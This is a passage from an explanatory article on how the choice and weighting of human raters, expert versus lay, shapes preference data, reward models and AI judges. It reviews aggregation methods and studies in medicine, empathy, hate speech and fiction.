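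The full method keeps more than one number for each rater, estimating how often they give each label depending on which label is correct. This matters for a rater who approves nearly everything, because an "unsound" from them is much stronger evidence about an answer than a "sound".

The method works well when careless raters make scattered mistakes, but it can fail badly when most raters make the same mistake. If Ruth were instead a psychiatrist, and Omar and Pete both believed that people can safely stop antidepressants whenever they like, they might outvote her on 30 of the 100 items. She would then start with a score of 70%, and theirs would be higher. The weighting would reduce her influence on the items she got right. The votes would look the same if she had been careless and the other two had been correct.

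Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, tested a case like this with simulated raters. One of three raters was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, and all three labeled every question in five multiple-choice sets. Language models trained on Dawid and Skene's estimates answered between 18.6% and 35.1% of test questions correctly across the sets. Models trained on a majority vote did better on all five, at 28.5% to 43.0%. With real crowdworkers, who had labeled Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, Dawid and Skene's method did better, at 91.6% compared with 84.9% for majority vote.

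Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a different way to identify a knowledgeable minority's answer. Under their "surprisingly popular" rule, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore receives more votes than predicted, and the rule selects it.

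The same could happen with withdrawal. Suppose 70% of raters say that stopping suddenly causes no symptoms, and predict on average that 90% of raters will say so. The other 30% know that it does cause symptoms, but predict that 80% will say it doesn't. The average prediction for "no symptoms" across all raters is 87%, but only 70% choose it, so the rule selects "symptoms".

The "surprisingly popular" rule depends on the minority understanding the majority's beliefs better than the majority understands theirs. This can also be true of people with a fringe belief. Suppose 5% of raters think antidepressants never leave the body, and the other 95% have never heard this idea and expect almost nobody to hold it. The belief is then more common than predicted, so the rule selects it. A developer would also have to ask raters to predict each other's answers, since ordinary preference data doesn't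 include those predictions.

### What pooling does to a reward model

Preference learning usually pools the votes without doing any of this. If 80% of raters are lay people who choose Answer A 62% of the time, and 20% are experts who choose it 11% of the time, A wins 51.8% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.11). A's score is then 0.07 higher under the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts choices into scores.

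Lay raters alone would have given A a lead of 0.49, and experts alone would have given B a lead of 2.09. The pooled scores are almost equal, although neither group believes the answers are equally good. The pooled scores also depend heavily on who is recruited. If experts made up 25% of the pool instead of 20%, A would win just over 49% of comparisons and B would have the higher score.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the rater's expertise or the standard of judgment the rater applied. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes that the model has unlimited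 data, can represent any set of scores and sees every pair of answers equally often.

With two answers this is majority rule, but with three, the answer most raters rank first can lose. Suppose raters also see Answer C, the advice to stay on the drug. Sixty raters rank the answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70%, and the reward model gives it the highest score. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B.

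Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters under a Borda count may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, if the sixty pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. A crowdworker paid by the task probably has little reason to do this, but an organised group with a cause might.

Pooled votes also don't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If 80 of every 100 users lose one point of benefit from reading about it and the other 20 gain twenty each, the net benefit is 320 points. But the information loses the vote by 80 to 20, so the chatbot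 learns to leave it out.

If hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A vote against the Pell Grant information looks the same whether the voter finds it mildly tedious or harmful. They also warn against routinely giving strong preferences extra weight, because serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

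Their proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that some unrecorded factor is dividing the raters. They tested the model on Anthropic's public preference data, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without recording which was which.

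The range can also make a model more cautious. With the combined data, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. In the antidepressant example, a developer could use the same method to notice that raters disagree about A, but would still have to find out that the disagreement was between lay people and experts.

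### Giving each rater a reliability

Another approach is to keep track of who cast each vote and add a reliability for each rater, usually written β (beta), to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

A rater with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the answer with the higher score. If the better answer leads by one point, a rater with a β of 0.41 picks it 60% of the time and a rater with a β of 2.20 picks it 90% of the time. These β values equal the voting weights for the lay rater and the expert because, at a one-point lead, β and the voting weight are both the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right.

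This model works for raters who differ in care or skill, but it can't describe groups that lean in opposite directions. Since β is never negative, low reliability can reduce a rater's probability of choosing the higher-scored answer to 50%, but no lower. In the mixed pool, lay raters lean towards A and experts towards B. Whichever answer the model scores higher, the closest it can come to describing the group that leans the other way is to treat that group's choices as random.

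For a hundred votes from that pool, scoring B higher makes the observed choices about a hundred times as probable, because the experts agree with one another much more than the lay raters do. The fitted model would therefore reproduce the experts' preference and ignore the other 80% of the pool. That is a good result if the experts agree because they know about withdrawal, but the model would give the same result if they agreed only because people in their profession prefer a brisk tone.

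A single reliability for each person is also too crude, because a psychiatrist may judge an answer about antidepressants well and an answer about mortgages badly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the rater and the comparison. They trained software on feedback from four artificial raters with different specialities, using two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Sending each comparison to the most expert rater, rather than to a random one, raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on the balancing task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task.

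The gain on the balancing task is uncertain because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. More importantly, the researchers set the raters' expertise themselves, so they knew whom to ask. They acknowledge that nobody can look up real people's expertise in this way. They also point to comparisons that fall outside every rater's speciality. If one answer is stronger on pharmacology and the other on employment law, neither a psychiatrist nor a lawyer may be able to say which is better overall.

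### Deciding whom to ask

Expert judgments cost more, so a developer also has to decide when they are worth buying. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) treat this as a planning problem in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, where they call raters "teachers". At each step, the system either acts on what it has learned or pays a teacher to compare two items. It chooses by estimating how much the teacher's answer would improve its later decisions.

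In one simulation, the system recommended conferences to a doctoral student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were relevant. One professor answered at random, one was barely better than random, and one was almost always right. The system earned more reward than versions that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was given one at random, as happens in ordinary RLHF.

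In another simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests: a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 antigen test and a $62 laboratory test. The system identified the best of the simulated vaccines while buying few tests. Giving out vaccines at random without testing anyone scored slightly higher during the trial, but did not reveal which vaccine worked.

A less reliable teacher can be more useful than a perfectly reliable one. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfectly reliable teacher always picks the better item, whether it is slightly or far better. A less reliable teacher errs more often when the items are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. With a reliability parameter β of 1, a teacher picks an item that is better by 0.1 points about 52% of the time and one that is better by three points about 95% of the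 time.

This result is clever, but it depends on raters' mistakes following the formula. A lay rater who has never heard of withdrawal may choose A every time, however much better B is. Counting those choices would make A, the worse answer, look much better than B.

Barnett and colleagues assume that the system knows each teacher's reliability. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from repeated choices between the same two items, and their estimates were close to the true values in simulations with two teachers. But they also assume that all the teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. They warn that reliability estimates could track seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the system would stop consulting some groups and lose their perspective.

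### Learning from raters of unknown quality

REALM, the 2026 method that Ghiasvand and colleagues tested against Dawid and Skene's, estimates reliability while it trains the language model. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × P(label according to the model) + (1 − β) / K

Here K is the number of possible labels, and β runs from 0 for a guesser to 1 for a rater who always follows the model's prediction. If the model gives a label an 80% chance and there are four options, a rater with a β of 0.9 should choose that label about 75% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.1 about 31% of the time. Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together to make the actual labels as probable as possible, so labels from apparent guessers have little effect on the model.

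Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, REALM can work when each item has only one label, as most of the InstructGPT comparisons did. With one label for each of the Wikipedia comments, it reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training on the same labels. Across three sets of real crowdworker labels, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. It made almost no difference on a fourth set, in which trained raters of similar quality had identified emotions in Reddit comments. This is the result it should give when there are no unreliable raters to discount.

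The three successful tests used favourable pools. Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool only from the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers. An ordinary pool would probably have a narrower spread of accuracy and a smaller gain.

REALM also did well with the simulated raters on whom Dawid and Skene's method had failed, scoring between 39.4% and 64.8% on the five question sets. This is probably because the language model had already learned something about the subjects, so the accurate rater's labels fitted its predictions better than the other raters' labels did. This could also be a weakness, because if a model has learned a popular misconception from its training text, the raters who share it will look reliable.

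Preference data is also harder to work with because raters usually choose between only two options. A random guess is then right half the time, which makes a guesser harder to distinguish from a competent rater. On the one question set with two options, REALM estimated the reliability of a rater who was right 90% of the time at between 0.28 and 0.44, although it still ranked the raters in the right order. The method needs a fixed list of labels, and its tests used small models that classified text or answered multiple-choice questions. It is unclear whether REALM would help when training a chatbot on comparisons of long answers.

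### Choosing the jury openly

The methods above all try to discover whose votes deserve weight, whereas jury learning leaves that decision to the developer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for example six psychiatrists and six former patients. The software repeatedly draws suitable raters from the dataset, predicts their votes and reports the typical verdict, along with how often other juries of the same make-up would have decided differently.

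Gordon and colleagues tested how well models could predict individuals' toxicity ratings, using about 108,000 social media comments that some 17,000 people had rated from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding only demographic information, such as race, gender and politics, reduced the error to 0.81. Adding each person's rating history reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from information about the individual, which is a good reason not to treat "lay people" or "experts" as if each group had a single opinion.

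The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning brought both close to 0.6. When 18 online moderators designed juries for a hypothetical platform, they included far more non-White and non-binary people than the dataset did, and their juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

For the antidepressant question, the developer would have to decide how many experts to include, a choice that pooling hides. If lay raters and experts choose A at the rates in the mixed pool, a jury of twelve with two experts will lean towards A on average, and one with three experts will lean towards B. Jury learning can search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict, which would show the developer that the result depends on one seat, but it can't determine which jury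 is right. It also predicts votes from the dataset, so it can't reliably predict what psychiatrists would choose if the dataset includes very few of them.

### Mistakes and values can produce the same votes

Suppose the lay raters in the mixed pool want what the experts want, which is for the user to come off the drug safely, but 62% choose A because they don't know about withdrawal. Now suppose they do know about withdrawal and choose A because they think a worried person needs support more than another warning. The votes are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the votes has to give the same result, even though a developer has good reason to discount the lay raters in the first case and much less reason in the second.

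Nitzan and Paroush avoided this problem by assuming that the group has a common goal, and Freedman and colleagues assumed the same about their teachers. Without that assumption, a low reliability score may only mean that a rater wants something unusual. *Users as Annotators*, by Cai and Li, shows how this could happen to users. They estimate how attentive users are from how often they prefer a stronger chatbot's answers to a weaker one's, and discard votes from those who seem to choose at random. A careful user who likes the weaker chatbot's shorter answers would look inattentive, and her votes would be discarded.

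Cai and Li also give an example in which the votes fit two explanations equally well. A user picks the stronger chatbot's answer 60% of the time. She may be fully attentive and find its answers better in 60% of cases. Or its answers may always be better, and she may be attentive only a fifth of the time and choose at random otherwise. More votes of the same kind would never distinguish between these explanations, so Cai and Li use outside information about how much better the stronger chatbot is.

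Beliefs about what will happen next can have a similar effect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and someone who doubts it will prefer the longer one, even if both care equally about speed and safety. In an experiment, the researchers changed participants' preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities. A rater might similarly choose Answer A because he assumes the user will speak to her doctor anyway.

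A developer needs more than votes to tell these explanations apart. It could also ask each rater whether suddenly stopping an antidepressant can cause symptoms, and whether they expect the user to consult her doctor. If lay raters who know about withdrawal choose A as often as those who don't, ignorance of withdrawal probably isn't why A is popular.

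## Experiments comparing expert and lay ratings of the same answers

A developer can measure how much its choice of raters matters by having lay people and experts rate the same answers and comparing the ratings. Because the answers are identical, any difference must come from the raters or from how the researchers questioned them.

This kind of experiment can show that hiring psychiatrists instead of crowdworkers would change the training data, but not which group is right. If lay raters choose Answer A far more often than psychiatrists do, the lay raters may be mistaken about withdrawal or may value reassurance more. To tell which, researchers need an outside standard, such as a medical reference or the judgment of the person who asked the question.

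These experiments also need a control, because two groups of crowdworkers would disagree about some answers too. A gap between crowdworkers and experts is informative only if it is larger than the gap between two groups of the same kind.

### Two pools judging the same comparisons

MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. MultiPref assumes that raters within each pool are interchangeable and leaves this for others to test.

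Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts rating an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. With only two raters in a pool, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst breaks ties. The experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 29.8% of all items under one tie-breaking rule and on 2.5% under another.

Jha avoided the problem by concentrating on the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these, including cases where one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items. Dividing these same reversals by the whole dataset gives the low figure of 2.5%, because that rule counts every split pool as a tie.

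Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, an older set of human judgments that also covers six models. On 246 items without splits within either group, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group consisted of lay people, yet they named opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

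That similarity is a reason to be cautious about the 9.2%. Suppose all four raters came from a single population in which 80% prefer the first answer to every question and 20% the second. Two randomly chosen pairs would both be unanimous on 46% of items, and would pick opposite winners on 11% of those by chance. MultiPref has no second pair of crowdworkers to serve as a control, so the reversals alone don't show that experts want something different. Still, a developer who replaced one pair of raters with another would have trained on the opposite label for many items.

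### Why a ranking can survive when labels change

Jha also ranked the six models in each dataset twice, once with each pool's labels. The two rankings were identical in both datasets.

Experts can reverse many of the crowdworkers' verdicts without changing how the models rank, because a ranking adds up many comparisons and reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose crowdworkers prefer model X to model Y on 550 of 1,000 prompts, and experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 verdicts, 50 against X and 42 in its favour. X still wins 542 to 458, even though about one label in eleven has changed.

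The reversals rarely cancel exactly. In MultiPref, switching from the experts' labels to the crowdworkers' changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Shifts of that size can't close the largest gap between adjacent models in the ranking, which was 11.1 points, but the smallest gap was only 0.8 points. Jha calculated that the two models separated by that gap had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples. The two groups' identical rankings were therefore the most likely outcome, but not assured.

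Adding models to the same range of scores puts them closer together. Ten evenly spaced models would be 2.2 points apart, and each pair of neighbours would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps, changing the ranking, would then be about 86%. For twenty models it would be 99.97%. Jha extrapolated these figures from only six models and assumed that a change of raters affects each model independently. However, models on real leaderboards tend to be bunched more tightly, which makes swaps more likely.

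Reward models learn from single labels instead of totals. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe the usual training rule, in which the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the preferred answer. If the model scores A one point above B, it gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A label for A then produces a penalty of 0.31, and training widens A's lead a little. A label for B produces a penalty of 1.31, and training reduces A's lead nearly three times as strongly.

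Reversals that cancel out in a ranking can still affect a reward model. Suppose crowdworkers prefer model X's answers in 50 medical comparisons and its rivals' answers in 50 cooking comparisons, and experts reverse all 100 because X omits medical warnings but its recipes work. X's place in the ranking stays the same. But a reward model is fitted to the text of the answers, so the experts' labels could teach it to reward medical warnings, while the crowdworkers' labels could teach it not to. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement but didn't train any, so the size of the effect is unknown.

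Discarding every disputed comparison can harm a reward model. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The model trained on the comparisons with the most agreement correlated well with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.75) but less well with their ratings of relevance (0.51). The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate overall, with correlations of 0.35 for factual consistency and 0.74 for relevance. Keeping contradictory labels can also cause problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format.

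### AI judges and the crowd

Developers increasingly use a language model to judge answers, and check the judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Jha tested three such judges on MultiPref, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts':

| Judge | Agreement with crowdworkers | Agreement with experts |
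|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 46.9% | 43.2% |

A developer could therefore make the first judge look seven points better by validating it against crowdworkers instead of experts. The result also provides some of the evidence, missing from the reversals alone, that the two groups differ. If experts and crowdworkers were random draws from one population, the judges should match both equally often. The groups must therefore differ either in what they prefer or in how consistently they apply their preferences.

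Jha first suspected that the judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts because the crowd's labels were more consistent, and erratic labels are harder for any judge to match. If so, the most consistent judges should have favoured the crowd most strongly. They favoured it least, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The judges' developers may instead have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no access to the training records.

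The lean is small compared with the judges' other faults. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, that judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of items.

*The Generative Reasonable Person*, a 2025 legal study, found a similar tendency. It compared models' judgments with those of lay people and legal professionals who had answered the same questions, and most of the models were closer to the lay people. That suited the study's purpose of checking judges' assumptions about how ordinary people think, but it would be a drawback in a system meant to grade legal advice.

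AI judges can also miss distinctions that specialists make. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked answers against lists of legal issues and agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Commercial language models' agreement with the lawyers was only 0.62 to 0.74, and one model examined closely was too lenient because it accepted legal concepts that merely resembled the right ones. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers rated GPT-4.1 mini above Gemini 2.0 Flash for accuracy, completeness and clarity, although the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. An AI judge rated the two models almost equally.

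The problem extends to programming, where *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that the best AI judges matched developers' preferences only 6–18% above chance. These tests of legal answers and code compared specialists with AI judges, so they don't show whether lay people would have made the same mistakes. They are still a good reason not to assume an AI judge can stand in for a specialist.

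### Judging whether a reply is empathic

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether lay people can judge tone without expert help. They used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers rated the conversations on 21 measures, such as whether a reply validated the person's emotions or gave unwanted advice.

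The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. The experts' agreement with one another shows how much disagreement to expect among trained people, a useful control that MultiPref lacks.

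In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought the remark validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations with replies that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, whereas the experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

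The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts varied widely by measure. It was 0.70 on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, higher than the experts' median agreement with each other, but 0.14 on how far a reply would make the person feel "seen". The crowdworkers could recognise a warm sentence about as well as the experts, but the two groups differed on how it would affect the person who received it.

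For nine measures, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support, which are the best available standard for those measures. The crowdworkers' ratings were closer to these than the experts' ratings were on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers caution that the support-seekers and the crowdworkers may both have given generous ratings out of politeness.

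This is a serious objection, because weighted kappa penalises a strict rater even when she puts the replies in the right order. If a support-seeker rates three replies 5, 6 and 7 and an expert rates them 2, 3 and 4, the kappa is only about 0.13. Yet the expert would choose the same winner in every comparison, and preference learning uses comparisons. The result gives good reason to doubt that the experts knew how the support-seekers felt, but it doesn't show that crowdworkers would have chosen better between two replies.

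One group of crowdworkers still fell short of the experts after an hour of training, and averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came much closer to the experts, with a median kappa of 0.60. The researchers had given it worked examples along with the questions, which may be why it didn't show the tendency to favor the crowd's view that Jha found in judges choosing between general answers.

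### Mistakes that lay raters can't see

In medicine, researchers can measure whether an answer is accurate as well as whether people like it. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from the health website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers highly accurate and the rest less accurate.

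One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. That answer sounds appropriately cautious to someone who doesn't know what the surgery is for.

The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant saw ten questions, each with one answer drawn from 30 by doctors, 30 accurate ones by GPT-3 and 30 less accurate ones by GPT-3. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, they judged the answers without knowing the source:

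| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The participants gave the accurate GPT-3 answers slightly higher marks than the inaccurate ones. But they called 87% of the inaccurate answers valid and were about as willing to follow them as to follow the doctors' answers. They also found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', so clear writing may have influenced their opinion of the medical content. In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in GPT-3's accurate answers but not in its inaccurate ones.

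The physicians' accuracy ratings were an imperfect standard. An answer could count as inaccurate if one physician approved it and the other three said "maybe". Knowing the source also influenced the physicians' ratings. Three of the original four, who knew which answers came from the AI, rated them well below the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the two kinds about equally. Some of the answers counted as inaccurate may therefore have been acceptable, which would make the participants less gullible than they appear.

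*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a small study of newer models, found a similar difference between experts and lay people. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and ranked ChatGPT first for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. However, the researchers asked the physicians about accuracy and harm and the lay people about trust and ease of understanding, so the different rating questions may explain part of the gap. ChatGPT answers that physicians found more complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

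People who have experienced a problem may not notice errors in advice about it. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. Two researchers checked four chatbots' answers against guidance from support organisations and found 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. One common error was to recommend a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet address but doesn't stop spyware already on their phone.

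The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would feel about following the advice. They were most confident about advice from Aimee, a chatbot built for survivors of partner abuse, although its lead over ChatGPT and Claude was not statistically significant. The experts had judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots. Survivors' ratings did not differ detectably between the answers that the experts considered faultless and the rest, but only 22 answers were faultless, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

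The survivors identified problems that the technical checks could not. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be difficult while a spouse paid the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument. Fear of retaliation came up 72 times in their comments. The experts had also noticed that answers often lacked warnings about escalation, but Prakash and colleagues had left this question to the survivors because they could say which steps would be hard to take in their own homes.

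Lay raters are sometimes more discriminating about medicine. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients compared replies that a chatbot and physicians wrote to people with cancer. On messages that explained something, the panel found the two about equally complete and trustworthy. On messages that called for a medical decision, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were "slightly trustworthy" or lower, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

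### When the crowd and the expert agree

The expert and the crowdworkers agreed much more closely in a study of hate speech than in the empathy experiment. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. A domain expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels and matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (kappa = 0.73).

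Most of the expert's disagreements with the crowd were over comments that crowdworkers had disagreed on. The expert agreed with 96.3% of the crowd's unanimous labels and 71.8% of its split ones. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more (an average kappa of 0.65) than they agreed with one another (0.47), which suggests that majority voting removed many individual mistakes.

The wording of the task probably helped. In a trial run, the researchers asked ten people whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. They then split the judgment into two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. With a new set of crowdworkers, agreement rose to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49. The two questions made people distinguish hostility towards immigrants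 from criticism of a policy, which the single question had not required.

The 88.3% figure is encouraging, but it rests on one expert's judgment, and another expert might have judged differently. The researchers also removed two of their eight recruits, one for failing attention checks and one for agreeing too little with the others. Labeling a short comment is also easier than choosing between two long answers that differ in accuracy, length and tone.

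Lay people and experts can also favour the same medical answers. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, asked 36 health workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions about women's health, first on their own and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians rated the assisted answers higher for accuracy, safety and every other quality they assessed. Eight women without clinical training compared 128 pairs of answers and also favoured the assisted ones as more caring, more trustworthy and easier to understand. The two panels were asked different things about the answers, but a developer would have made the same decision by consulting either.

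### Errors, criteria and tone

Expertise matters most when an answer contains an error that only a trained person would notice, but that person needn't always be a leading specialist. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment with those of a hospital's drug information service. Three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience judged the answers without knowing their source. All three preferred the service's answers and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. With only three judges, this is weak evidence, but it suggests a junior doctor may be good enough for some comparisons.

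More expertise doesn't always make a rater stricter. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated a set of answers by people and ChatGPT 4.32 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated the same answers 3.95. The two groups differed most on reliability. Perhaps the specialists could confirm statements the other clinicians were unsure about.

Other gaps arise because experts apply a criterion that lay people don't share. Crowdworkers came fairly close to the experts on empathy when they could look for something definite in the text, such as an attempt to explore the person's feelings. The two-part question about immigrants worked in a similar way, and the lists of criteria that professionals now write for AI companies also give raters something definite to look for. But if a criterion reflects an idea of good support that professionals hold and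 the people being supported don't, teaching it to crowdworkers would make them agree with the experts without making them better judges for the user.

Lay people and professionals sometimes agree on tone. A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues found that health professionals rated a chatbot's replies to patients as better and more empathic than physicians' replies. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the same result from a large online sample. Those participants also saw more empathy in replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who wrote them, so raters who know the source may not be judging only the words.

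People can also rate an answer highly without wanting to rely on whoever wrote it. Participants in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) rated AI answers above therapists' answers on every measure, but strongly preferred to go to a human therapist for help. Gaps between expert and lay ratings are even harder to interpret in fiction, which has no correct answers to check the ratings against.

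Coyne's advice to judge accuracy and style separately would also make disagreements between crowdworkers and psychiatrists easier to interpret. If crowdworkers think Answer A covers the risks and psychiatrists don't, the developer can check a pharmacology reference to see who is right. If crowdworkers find A kinder and psychiatrists think Answer B is kind enough, a reference can't resolve the disagreement, and the developer should ask people who have wanted to stop the drug themselves.

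## Experiments in creative writing, where no answer key exists

A developer can't look up which of two short stories is better, so when trained and untrained readers disagree about fiction, the developer has only their choices and reasons as evidence. Fiction is therefore a useful way to test what expertise adds when there are few facts to get wrong.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained writers with chatbots. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Three writers imitated each of 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Stephen King. Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a scene from the author's work, then wrote the scene in that style in up to 450 words. Three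 models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

Readers then compared a human and an AI version of the same scene without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written version. When judging style, they also saw the original and chose the version closer to it in style. The 28 writers were the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the US and the UK, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific. The two groups made 10,920 comparisons in total.

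### What an odds ratio of 0.13 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that trained readers strongly preferred the human versions, while general readers mildly preferred the AI ones. On quality, the odds ratio for AI was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers.

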